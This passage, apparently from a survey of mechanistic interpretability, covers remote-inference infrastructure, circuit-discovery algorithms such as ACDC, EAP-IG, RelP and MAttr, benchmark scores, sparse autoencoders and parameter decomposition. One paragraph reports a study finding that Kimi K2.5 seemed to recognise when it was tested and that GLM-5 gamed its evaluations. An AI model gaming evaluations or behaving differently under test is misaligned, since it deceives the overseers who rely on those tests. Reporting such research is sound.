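The activations for a thousand tokens are easy to store but can be slow to transfer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested remote tools over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. At that speed, the residual stream for 1,000 tokens would take 22 seconds to arrive and the MLP activations 76 seconds. If the server calculates the logit difference, it has to send back only one number. Avoiding these transfers is a large part of NDIF's advantage over Petals, an earlier system that sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then back.

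Researchers can also save fewer activations, such as those from just one layer or the last token of each prompt. That works when they already know where to look, but a broad search has to cover many sites.

### Models split over several GPUs

At two bytes each, the parameters of the same 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. Engineers can put different layers on different GPUs or split each layer across GPUs. If they split each layer, each GPU holds only some of the MLP neurons. The GPUs then add up their results, so each has a complete copy of the residual stream. The vLLM plugin can therefore save the residual stream from a single GPU, but an experiment on a particular neuron has to run on the GPU that computes it. NDIF handles split models by sending the whole experiment to every GPU involved.

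The circuit-tracer paper describes a library designed for models that fit on one GPU. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps part of them on disk and loads that part as needed. A later release of circuit-tracer adds transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but these require an experimental nnsight version of the library that is slower and less memory-efficient.

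### Small numerical differences and mixture-of-experts models

Two programs can implement the same model and still produce slightly different numbers. Older versions of TransformerLens rearranged a model's weights on loading, for example by merging the scaling weights of layer normalisation into the next matrix. This leaves the model's output mathematically unchanged, but rounding at each step introduces small differences. The rearrangement also changes some intermediate values, so activations saved with and without it are not interchangeable. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for them to be rearranged.

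Rounding errors matter more in mixture-of-experts models, which have several MLPs, or experts, in a layer. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the top few run. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one runs, and the layer's output jumps. In half-precision tests on Mixtral, one of these models, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the logits' absolute error. That is negligible compared with the average logit difference of 3.56 in the indirect-object task, but it could obscure a very weak edge. Using the original weights or more precise numbers reduces the problem.

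Even at higher precision, a patch can change the router's choice in a later layer, so the measured effect can include the effect of switching to a different expert. To separate that effect from the rest, a researcher would have to record the router's choices and repeat the patch with those choices held fixed.

### Long agent transcripts

AI agents can produce transcripts far longer than the prompts in most circuit studies. Hanna and colleagues point out that the number of active transcoder features grows in proportion to input length. The table of possible connections between these features grows with the square of their number. A transcript 100 times as long as a prompt would have roughly 100 times as many active features and 10,000 times as many table entries.

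The library can limit how many features it analyses, and one release sets the default at 7,500. A 7,500-by-7,500 table has about 56 million entries, which is manageable, but on a long transcript the limit would leave out most of the active features. A practical alternative is to scan the whole transcript with probes that need little compute and trace only a few important tokens. The explanation then depends on whether the probes found the right tokens.

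### Released sets of trained features

Many circuit methods need sparse autoencoders or transcoders, and training these for a large model takes a lot of computing resources. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens. Storing the input and output of every MLP layer for that many tokens would take about 3.7 TB at two bytes per number. The same data for the 70-billion-parameter model above would take 262 TB. Researchers can avoid this storage by training on activations as the model produces them, but they must then run the model again for each new set of features.

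Outside researchers therefore rely heavily on released sets. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. The autoencoders cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer. The release includes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features for all layers, and residual-stream dictionaries of about a million features for four layers of each model. It also includes separate versions for the chat models. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters in total.

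The trained features can take up more space than the model they describe. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a transcoder with 262,144 features needs one vector of 8,192 numbers to read each feature and another to write it. That makes 4.3 billion parameters per layer and 344 billion over 80 layers, almost five times as many as the model itself has.

Cross-layer transcoders are larger still, because each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. With the same number of features in each layer, an 80-layer model would need 3,240 sets of writing vectors instead of 80. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation with specialised code and started training from features they had already found in single layers. Even so, they released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

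### Who has access to the weights

All of these tools need the model's weights, or a server that has the weights and allows interventions. Commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only accept inputs and return outputs, so outsiders cannot inspect or change the computation in between. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer a service like NDIF while keeping their weights secret, since the experiments would run on the companies' own machines. Anthropic already had an internal system for remote experiments, called Garçon. It let researchers run arbitrary code on a model, so sharing one copy between users was unsafe and each user needed a separate one.

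Even when a model's weights are open, someone has to pay for the GPUs to run it. NDIF offers free computing to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to its *The Fabric*, and anyone can install nnsight on their own hardware. In the 2024 survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 60.6% of the interpretability papers published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Larger open models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected that engineering and computing costs were part of the reason.

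The choice of model can affect the findings. Read and colleagues (2026), cited by the developers of the vLLM plugin, found that Kimi K2.5 showed signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations. They did not find the same behaviour in smaller models.

Outsiders studying a closed model can at best look for the same mechanism in other models. Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Hanna and colleagues found similar results in Gemma-2 2B for two of the Anthropic examples. These results make it more likely that the mechanisms are common in language models, but they cannot confirm the account of Claude.

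## Searching for a circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit by hand, working backwards from the output. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated this routine with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), presented in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the units. ACDC then selects which edges to keep, and a person has to work out what the remaining components do.

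### How ACDC removes edges

ACDC starts from the model's whole computational graph and a threshold τ, which the researcher sets.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input, so that each node comes up only after all the nodes that read from it.
3. For each edge into the current node, replace what the edge carries with its corrupted value and run the model on the clean prompts. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values.
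4. If this moves the output further from the full model's output by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Return the edges that are left.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $P(t)$ is the full model's probability for token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is the circuit's. It equals 0 when the two agree on every token.

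The threshold limits how much divergence each removal can add, but not the total. With τ at 0.01, two hundred removals that each add 0.009 would produce a divergence of 1.8, though no single removal crosses the threshold. The result also depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. In an OR arrangement of two heads, ACDC discards whichever head it tests first and keeps the other.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had traced by hand. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. One run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. On the indirect-object task, a run with τ = 0.0575 returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had named.

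Other settings gave worse results. The table shows how well each method separated the edges of the hand-traced circuit from all other edges, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The docstring task uses a four-layer model that fills in variable names in Python documentation. Subnetwork probing is an alternative method that learns which components to keep.

| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own metric | Subnetwork probing with KL divergence |
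|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 |

The metric for the indirect-object task is the logit difference. Removing a negative name mover raises this difference, so ACDC counts the removal as an improvement and never keeps these heads. When ACDC used KL divergence instead, it did find them, but only at thresholds so low that it also kept heads outside the known circuit.

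The choice of ablation mattered just as much. On a tiny transformer compiled from a known program for reversing a list, ACDC scored 0.2 when activations were replaced with corrupted ones and a perfect 1 when they were replaced with zeros. The correct circuit is known for that transformer, but the reference circuits for the language tasks were found by people and may be missing edges. Some of the edges counted as ACDC's errors may therefore belong in the circuit.

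### Why one run per edge does not scale

Each attention head has three inputs (query, key and value). Each of these can read from the token embedding and from every component in earlier layers. An MLP layer also reads from the heads in its own layer, and the final output reads from everything. A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads and one MLP per layer therefore has

$$E=(3H+1)\left[L+\frac{(H+1)L(L-1)}{2}\right]+LH+(H+1)L+1$$

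edges. ACDC needs at least one forward pass for each. The last column below assumes a tenth of a second per pass, which is generous for the larger models.

| Layers × heads per layer | Heads and MLPs | Edges | Time for one pass per edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 (GPT-2 small) | 156 | 32,491 | 54 minutes |
| 32 × 32 | 1,056 | 1,592,881 | 44 hours |
| 96 × 96 (GPT-3) | 9,312 | 127,876,753 | 148 days |

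From the first row to the last, the number of components grows 60-fold and the number of edges about 3,900-fold. (Conmy and colleagues give 32,923 edges for GPT-2 small. Their count differs from the table's by 432, which matches three extra links inside each of the 144 heads.) Smaller units give far more edges to search. GPT-2 small has about 623 million possible edges between MLP neurons in different layers.

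ACDC's running time on GPT-2 small varied a lot. The nine-head run took eight minutes on one A100 GPU because it treated each head's three inputs as one. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the result of each patch instead of running it. Write $m(a)$ for the metric as a function of a single activation $a$. Patching moves that activation from its clean to its corrupted value. If $m$ is close to a straight line over that range, then

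$$m(a_{\text{corrupted}})-m(a_{\text{clean}})\;\approx\;(a_{\text{corrupted}}-a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted values of every activation in the model, and one backward pass gives the gradient of the metric with respect to each activation. These three passes are enough to score every component, however many there are.

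Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to edges. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes $v$'s input by exactly the change in $u$'s output. The score is therefore

$$(u_{\text{corrupted}}-u_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial(\text{input to }v)}.$$

GPT-2 small has 157 possible senders and 445 receiving inputs, connected by 32,491 edges. The same three passes produce one set of vectors for the senders and another for the inputs. Each edge's score is then just a product of vectors from the two sets.

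The estimate fails when the metric is far from a straight line. Suppose a model outputs $\min(a,1)$, the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But at $a=2$ the output is flat and the gradient is 0, which gives an estimate of

$$(0-2)\times 0=0.$$

A component that fully determines the output therefore gets no credit.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along the path between the two values. Between 0 and 1 the gradient is 1, and between 1 and 2 it is 0, so the average is 0.5. The estimate becomes

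$$(0-2)\times 0.5=-1,$$

which is correct. For one activation changed on its own, the full average always gives the exact answer, because adding up a function's slope along a path recovers its total change. In practice, researchers sample a few points. With five, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimate is −0.8.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) combines this method with edge scores. The version that needs less compute moves the input embeddings from corrupted to clean in a few steps and computes the gradients for all edges at each step. This changes all activations together, so the guarantee for a single activation no longer holds. A more careful version moves the activations of one layer at a time, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers.

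*CircuitKIT* recommends EAP-IG as its default method. Punzo and colleagues also chose it for their work on people and things, partly because a newer version with a better path is reportedly about five times slower.

EAP-IG is a fast, practical way to narrow down a search, but its smallest circuits may be unreliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared it with ACDC on one task, using models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15% and needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful.

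### Two other repairs: AtP* and RelP

AtP*, which János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, makes two changes to attribution patching. One is to recalculate the attention weights exactly for a patched query or key, and use the gradient only from that point on. This helps when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. A small change to the head's query then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the whole query might move the head's attention elsewhere.

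The other change deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.7 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.3. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −1.0, the component scores 0. AtP* runs one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. The pass that blocks the cancelling layer gives 1.0, so the component's average score is no longer 0.

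RelP (relevance patching) keeps to a single backward pass but changes its rules. In the version that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used on Llama 3.1 8B, the backward pass treats several quantities as constants:

- the number by which normalisation divides the residual stream
- the attention weights
- the part of each neuron's activation function that makes it nonlinear

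Where two varying quantities are multiplied together, the gradient through each is halved so that the product isn't counted twice. The forward pass doesn't change.

The $\min(a,1)$ example shows why this can work. At $a=2$ the output is 1, which is $a$ times 0.5. Holding the 0.5 constant gives a slope of 0.5 and an estimate of $(0-2)\times0.5=-1$, which is right. But if the corrupted value is 1 instead of 0, the true effect is 0 and this rule gives −0.5. Integrated gradients would give 0.

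On a subject-verb agreement test, RelP matched or beat integrated gradients in almost all settings, using one backward pass instead of ten. But RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it doesn't measure a component's effect on where later heads attend, and an average score can hide this omission. In the indirect-object circuit, the main function of the S-inhibition heads is to change where later heads attend.

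### Learning which parts to keep

A gradient score considers one edge at a time. A learned mask considers all of them together. Each component or edge gets a number α between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a mixture:

$$\alpha\times(\text{normal activation})+(1-\alpha)\times(\text{corrupted activation}).$$

Gradient descent adjusts the α values while the model's parameters stay fixed. It minimizes the difference between the output and the full model's output, plus a penalty of strength λ for each part kept. At the end, the algorithm rounds every α to 0 or 1.

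Subnetwork probing learns such a mask for components such as heads and MLPs. Edge pruning learns one for edges, and its developers ran it on CodeLlama-13B. Because the mask values are trained together, training can reveal that two edges matter only as a pair. But each choice of λ gives a circuit of one size, so comparing sizes requires retraining. Rounding can also change the result. For example, two edges left at 0.5 may together carry enough signal, but rounding both down removes it all.

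A flexible mask can also find a circuit where there is none. Conmy and colleagues ran their methods on a network with shuffled weights, which had no real mechanism for the task. With zero ablation, subnetwork probing could still find parts that improved the score. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses a different penalty, which limits how much information passes through the mask. On GPT-2 small, it recovered the indirect-object circuit better than the other methods tested but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than.

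Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, removed the need to train a mask for each size. Their method, MAttr, learns one score $s$ per component. At each training step it draws a random budget $k$ and sets

$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

choosing $c_k$ so that the α values add up to $k$. With three components that score 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every component's share rises with the budget, so a single training run produces a ranking that works for all sizes.

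They also proved that after one step of simple gradient descent, MAttr's expected scores equal those of integrated gradients, one of the gradient methods. MAttr can correct these scores in later steps.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until 2025, most new methods came with their own tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track has four tasks: indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark tests each model only on tasks it can do, and keeps part of the test data private.

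A method submits circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. The benchmark measures each circuit's faithfulness $f$, the share of the gap between the corrupted and the full model that the circuit recovers. It then calculates two scores over all sizes $k$:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, so lower is better. The two scores describe different circuits, because a method selects the edges that help most for CPR and the edges with the largest effects in either direction for CMD.

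Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published results on the private test data, including these:

| Task and model | Edge attribution patching: CPR | EAP-IG: CPR | Edge attribution patching: CMD | EAP-IG: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
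| Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Harder ARC questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Random circuits have a CMD of around 0.7, so both methods find real structure. Integrated gradients helps most with CPR. The circuits from both methods match the model's behaviour less closely on the harder science questions, where a circuit would be most informative.

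Exact patching of every edge does not always score highest. It reached a CPR of 2.30 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but only 1.21 in Qwen, where EAP-IG reached 1.63. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: the method is so slow that they had to use fewer prompts, and even an exact measurement of one edge may not predict what happens when many edges change at once.

Combining methods brought further gains in the 2025 shared task. One team started edge pruning from EAP-IG's scores and then averaged the result with three gradient methods, which raised the CPR for GPT-2 small to 2.43. Another team removed edges whose effect had an unstable sign, helping on some prompts and hurting on others. Their circuits had some of the lowest CMD scores.

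By September 2026, MAttr was first on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for second place. But CPR is a flawed measure. A circuit that exactly matched the model at every size would score only about 1. MAttr's circuits scored higher because they left out the parts of the model that reduce its preference for the right answer, so on average they favoured that answer more than five times as strongly as the model does.

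*Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which presents a competing method, attributes most of MAttr's lead to this overshoot. On the public test data, that method had a lower CPR but matched the model's behaviour more closely.

Arora and colleagues note that CPR also favours large circuits. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges determine only about a tenth of the score, but the hand-traced indirect-object circuit, as Conmy and colleagues reconstructed it, has 1,041 edges, or about 3% of the total. Arora and colleagues therefore added a "compactness" score, which gives small circuits more weight and counts only whether the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. On this measure, MAttr is sometimes ahead of integrated gradients and sometimes slightly behind, depending on the units.

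So the benchmark supports EAP-IG as a starting point that takes little compute, and MAttr as the best way to find parts that promote an answer. It doesn't show that MAttr gives the best explanation of what the model does. Faithfulness is also an imperfect measure. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that it ranked the worse of two equally large circuits higher in 13% to 24% of comparisons.

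### Recent proposals for cheaper search

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which finds circuits without interventions. It records activations on many prompts and uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. A penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones become the circuit's edges.

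CircuitLasso was tested on 17 small transformers, 16 of which perform synthetic tasks. They come from a collection whose developers trained known circuits into the models. CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the known ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for edge attribution patching. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per task, compared with 49.1 for EAP-IG and 33.7 for edge attribution patching.

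Saving half a minute on a tiny model matters little, but faster searches could be important for sparse autoencoder features, which far outnumber heads. On Gemma-2 9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features relevant to predicting a person's profession, while an intervention-based method took 908. However, that test ranked the features of a single layer. The only circuit traced across several layers of features was in GPT-2 small.

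A more basic objection is that regression finds features that vary together, but one may not cause the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suspect that it arises because the two occur together in the training text. The links CircuitLasso finds are therefore best treated as candidates to test by patching.

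*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) tries to avoid starting a new search for each behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small, rewarding the agent for keeping the circuit small and faithful. Khadka trained the agent on twelve behaviours (four variants each of the indirect-object, Greater-Than and docstring tasks), then applied it to seven others without further training.

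The agent found a circuit with 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997 for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. For a simple logic puzzle, its circuit had 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of only 0.826, but a little extra training reduced the circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.920.

Some skill at pruning clearly carries over, but Khadka concedes that a separate search for each behaviour still gives smaller circuits with less compute. The agent is given only the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, so it cannot recover anything that EAP-IG missed. The experiments all used GPT-2 small, and whether one agent could work across different models is an open question.

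A third approach reduces the time and memory each ACDC run needs by storing numbers with fewer bits. With 8 bits instead of 32, though, the effect of a single edge can be rounded to zero, and ACDC then removes the edge. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, keep full precision for the attention head under test and use lower precision elsewhere. This cut ACDC's running time by up to 80% and its memory use by up to 30%.

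They tested it on GPT-2 and two smaller models. An 80% cut makes the search five times faster, which would shrink the 148 days in the earlier estimate to 30. This is useful for anyone who already runs ACDC on small models, but it doesn't solve the scaling problem, because going from GPT-2 small to a model with GPT-3's layout multiplies the number of edges by about 3,900.

Hierarchical graph decomposition would reduce the number of tests instead. The algorithm groups closely connected nodes into clusters, discards the clusters that seem unimportant, and splits up the rest until it reaches single nodes. Discarding large clusters early saves the most tests, but it can also remove components that matter. For example, a cluster that contains both a name mover and a negative name mover may have almost no net effect, so the search would discard both. The final circuit could still score well on faithfulness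 without them, because their effects cancel.

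## Choosing the units, from attention heads to neurons, learned features and weights

A search algorithm can only choose among the units that a researcher gives it. Wang and colleagues used attention heads for the indirect-object circuit, but they could have used whole layers, single neurons, learned features or pieces of the weight matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, the options look like this:

| Unit | How many | Extra training needed | Main difficulty |
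|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 1,024 heads, 32 MLP layers | None | One head can do several jobs, and several heads can share one job |
| MLP neurons | 458,752 | None | Some respond to unrelated things, and attention has no equivalent |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 32,768 in a dictionary eight times as wide as the residual stream | One autoencoder per site | The features only approximate the activations |
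| Weight components | The researcher sets a maximum | A decomposition of each weight matrix | Hard to train on large models |

Heads and layers suit a first pass because there are few enough to patch one at a time and they are parts of the model itself. Finer units should be easier to describe, but researchers disagree about which ones the model uses.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from one place in a model. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

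$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ detects one feature, the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that feature stands for, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. In its original form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

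The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Once the SAE is trained, a researcher can patch or ablate a single $f_i$ just like a neuron. But the loss measures only how accurately the SAE reconstructs $x$ and how few features it uses. It doesn't measure what later layers do with $x$, so the SAE can learn a feature that plays no part in the model's computation.

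### Reconstruction error, splitting and absorption

The loss penalizes feature strength as well as reconstruction error, so the SAE underestimates how strong features are. Suppose one feature fully accounts for an activation of size 1. At strength $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f=1-\lambda/2$. If $\lambda=0.2$, the SAE gives the feature a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Many newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still can't reconstruct the vector exactly.

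Models predict worse without the part of their activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. For OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE on one layer of GPT-4, the figure was 10%. A circuit normally needs SAEs at many layers, where the errors can build up. Researchers often add the error back as an extra node. This restores the output, but nobody can tell what the node means.

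Feature splitting is a different fault. A small dictionary might have one feature for city names, while a larger one has separate features for capitals, ports and cities in Texas. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for every text in the training data. A researcher who picks the dictionary size therefore also picks how finely to divide concepts, and circuits built from different dictionaries can have different nodes.

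David Chanin and colleagues described a related fault, absorption, in 2024. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". If each has strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the penalty is 2λ. But the "short" feature can learn a direction that already includes "begins with S", and then rebuild the same vector alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training favours the smaller penalty, so the general feature is inactive on "short". A researcher who ablates the general feature to remove all the model's information about initial S will miss that word, and the feature's label doesn't show the exception.

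Readable features are also weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs, probes and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan appeared to find responses to human emotions.

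### Splitting up the weights

SAEs decompose activations, which are the results of a computation, while parameter decomposition splits up the weights that do the computing. Its first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looked for components that add up to the model's parameters, with each input needing only a few of them. Lee Sharkey of Goodfire, an interpretability company, called this a sort of "model unmerging" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. But each APD component was as large as the whole model, so a thousand components took up a thousand times the memory.

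*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the components much smaller. It writes each weight matrix as a sum,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

in which component $c$ measures how much of the direction $v_c$ the input contains and writes that amount of $u_c$. A second network estimates how important each component is for each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm multiplies every component by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, and requires the model's output to stay about the same. A component with $g_c=1$ always stays. One with $g_c=0$ can be anywhere between absent and fully present, and the output shouldn't depend on which. Another penalty keeps the $g_c$ values low.

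The random amounts help detect components that matter but cancel each other out. Suppose two components write +3 and −3 in the same direction. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all "unimportant" components at once could wrongly include them. Scaling them by random amounts such as 0.9 and 0.2 instead gives $2.7-0.6=2.1$, which shows that both matter. The random amounts also discourage splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because the copies that are supposed to be idle would be partly switched on and would distort the output.

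Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replaced some of the random amounts with ones found by an adversarial search for the mixture that damages the output most. They used this version, called VPD, to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. When the researchers varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the 10,000). Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

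VPD also handled attention better than dividing it into heads would. One head in the second layer looked like a standard previous-token head, but other heads in that layer also attended to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one component of the query weights and one of the key weights. Both components extend across the heads, so using heads as nodes would have split the mechanism. Ablating that query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query components barely changed it.

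The decomposition is still a rough copy of the model. With all its components at full strength, it predicted text as well as the original model had after 82% of its training. With only the components judged important, it matched the original model after 8% to 12% of its training. A longer adversarial search found combinations of "unimportant" components whose removal severely damaged the output, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an adversary can exploit noise that never matters in practice, but they would like theirs to withstand more.

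Scaling up is the bigger problem. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one MLP matrix in Gemma-2 2B. They then gave a language model four texts that activated one component and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, the same as chance. With components from their own method, ASPD, it succeeded 62% of the time. ASPD uses an SAE-style feature to switch each weight component on and off, and trains the components to reproduce the output of that one matrix instead of the whole model's. They also applied ASPD to a single attention matrix in Qwen3-8B.

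That is progress on size, but it may bring back the problem of splitting. VPD's main protection against splitting is the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped this requirement in ASPD because it gave mixed or worse results in their tests. That leaves ASPD with a reconstruction loss and a limit on the number of active features, much like an SAE.

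### Circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Using neurons as units requires no additional training and leaves no reconstruction error, but most circuit researchers had set them aside as polysemantic. In the study that applied RelP to Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues checked whether circuits of neurons have to be larger than circuits of SAE features.

Their task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs with everything else set to its mean. They measured both faithfulness and completeness. Completeness is the share of the logit difference that remains when the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

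Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the 14,336 activations inside the layer, just before the last matrix multiplication, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the MLP's nonlinear function, which acts on each activation separately and so favors aligning concepts with individual neurons. The last matrix then mixes the neurons, and nothing makes concepts align with individual entries of the result.

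With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position where the circuit uses them, were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. The connections were less compact, since keeping over 80% of the behaviour took about 100,000 edges between neurons.

Agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also traced questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. On this question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had found the same categories in a different model,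 using learned features.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "states" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

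These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do what their labels suggest, but they don't explain the other 234. Hand-picking the neurons with meaningful descriptions also makes the circuit look tidier than it is. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cammarata's case that networks are "already clean"

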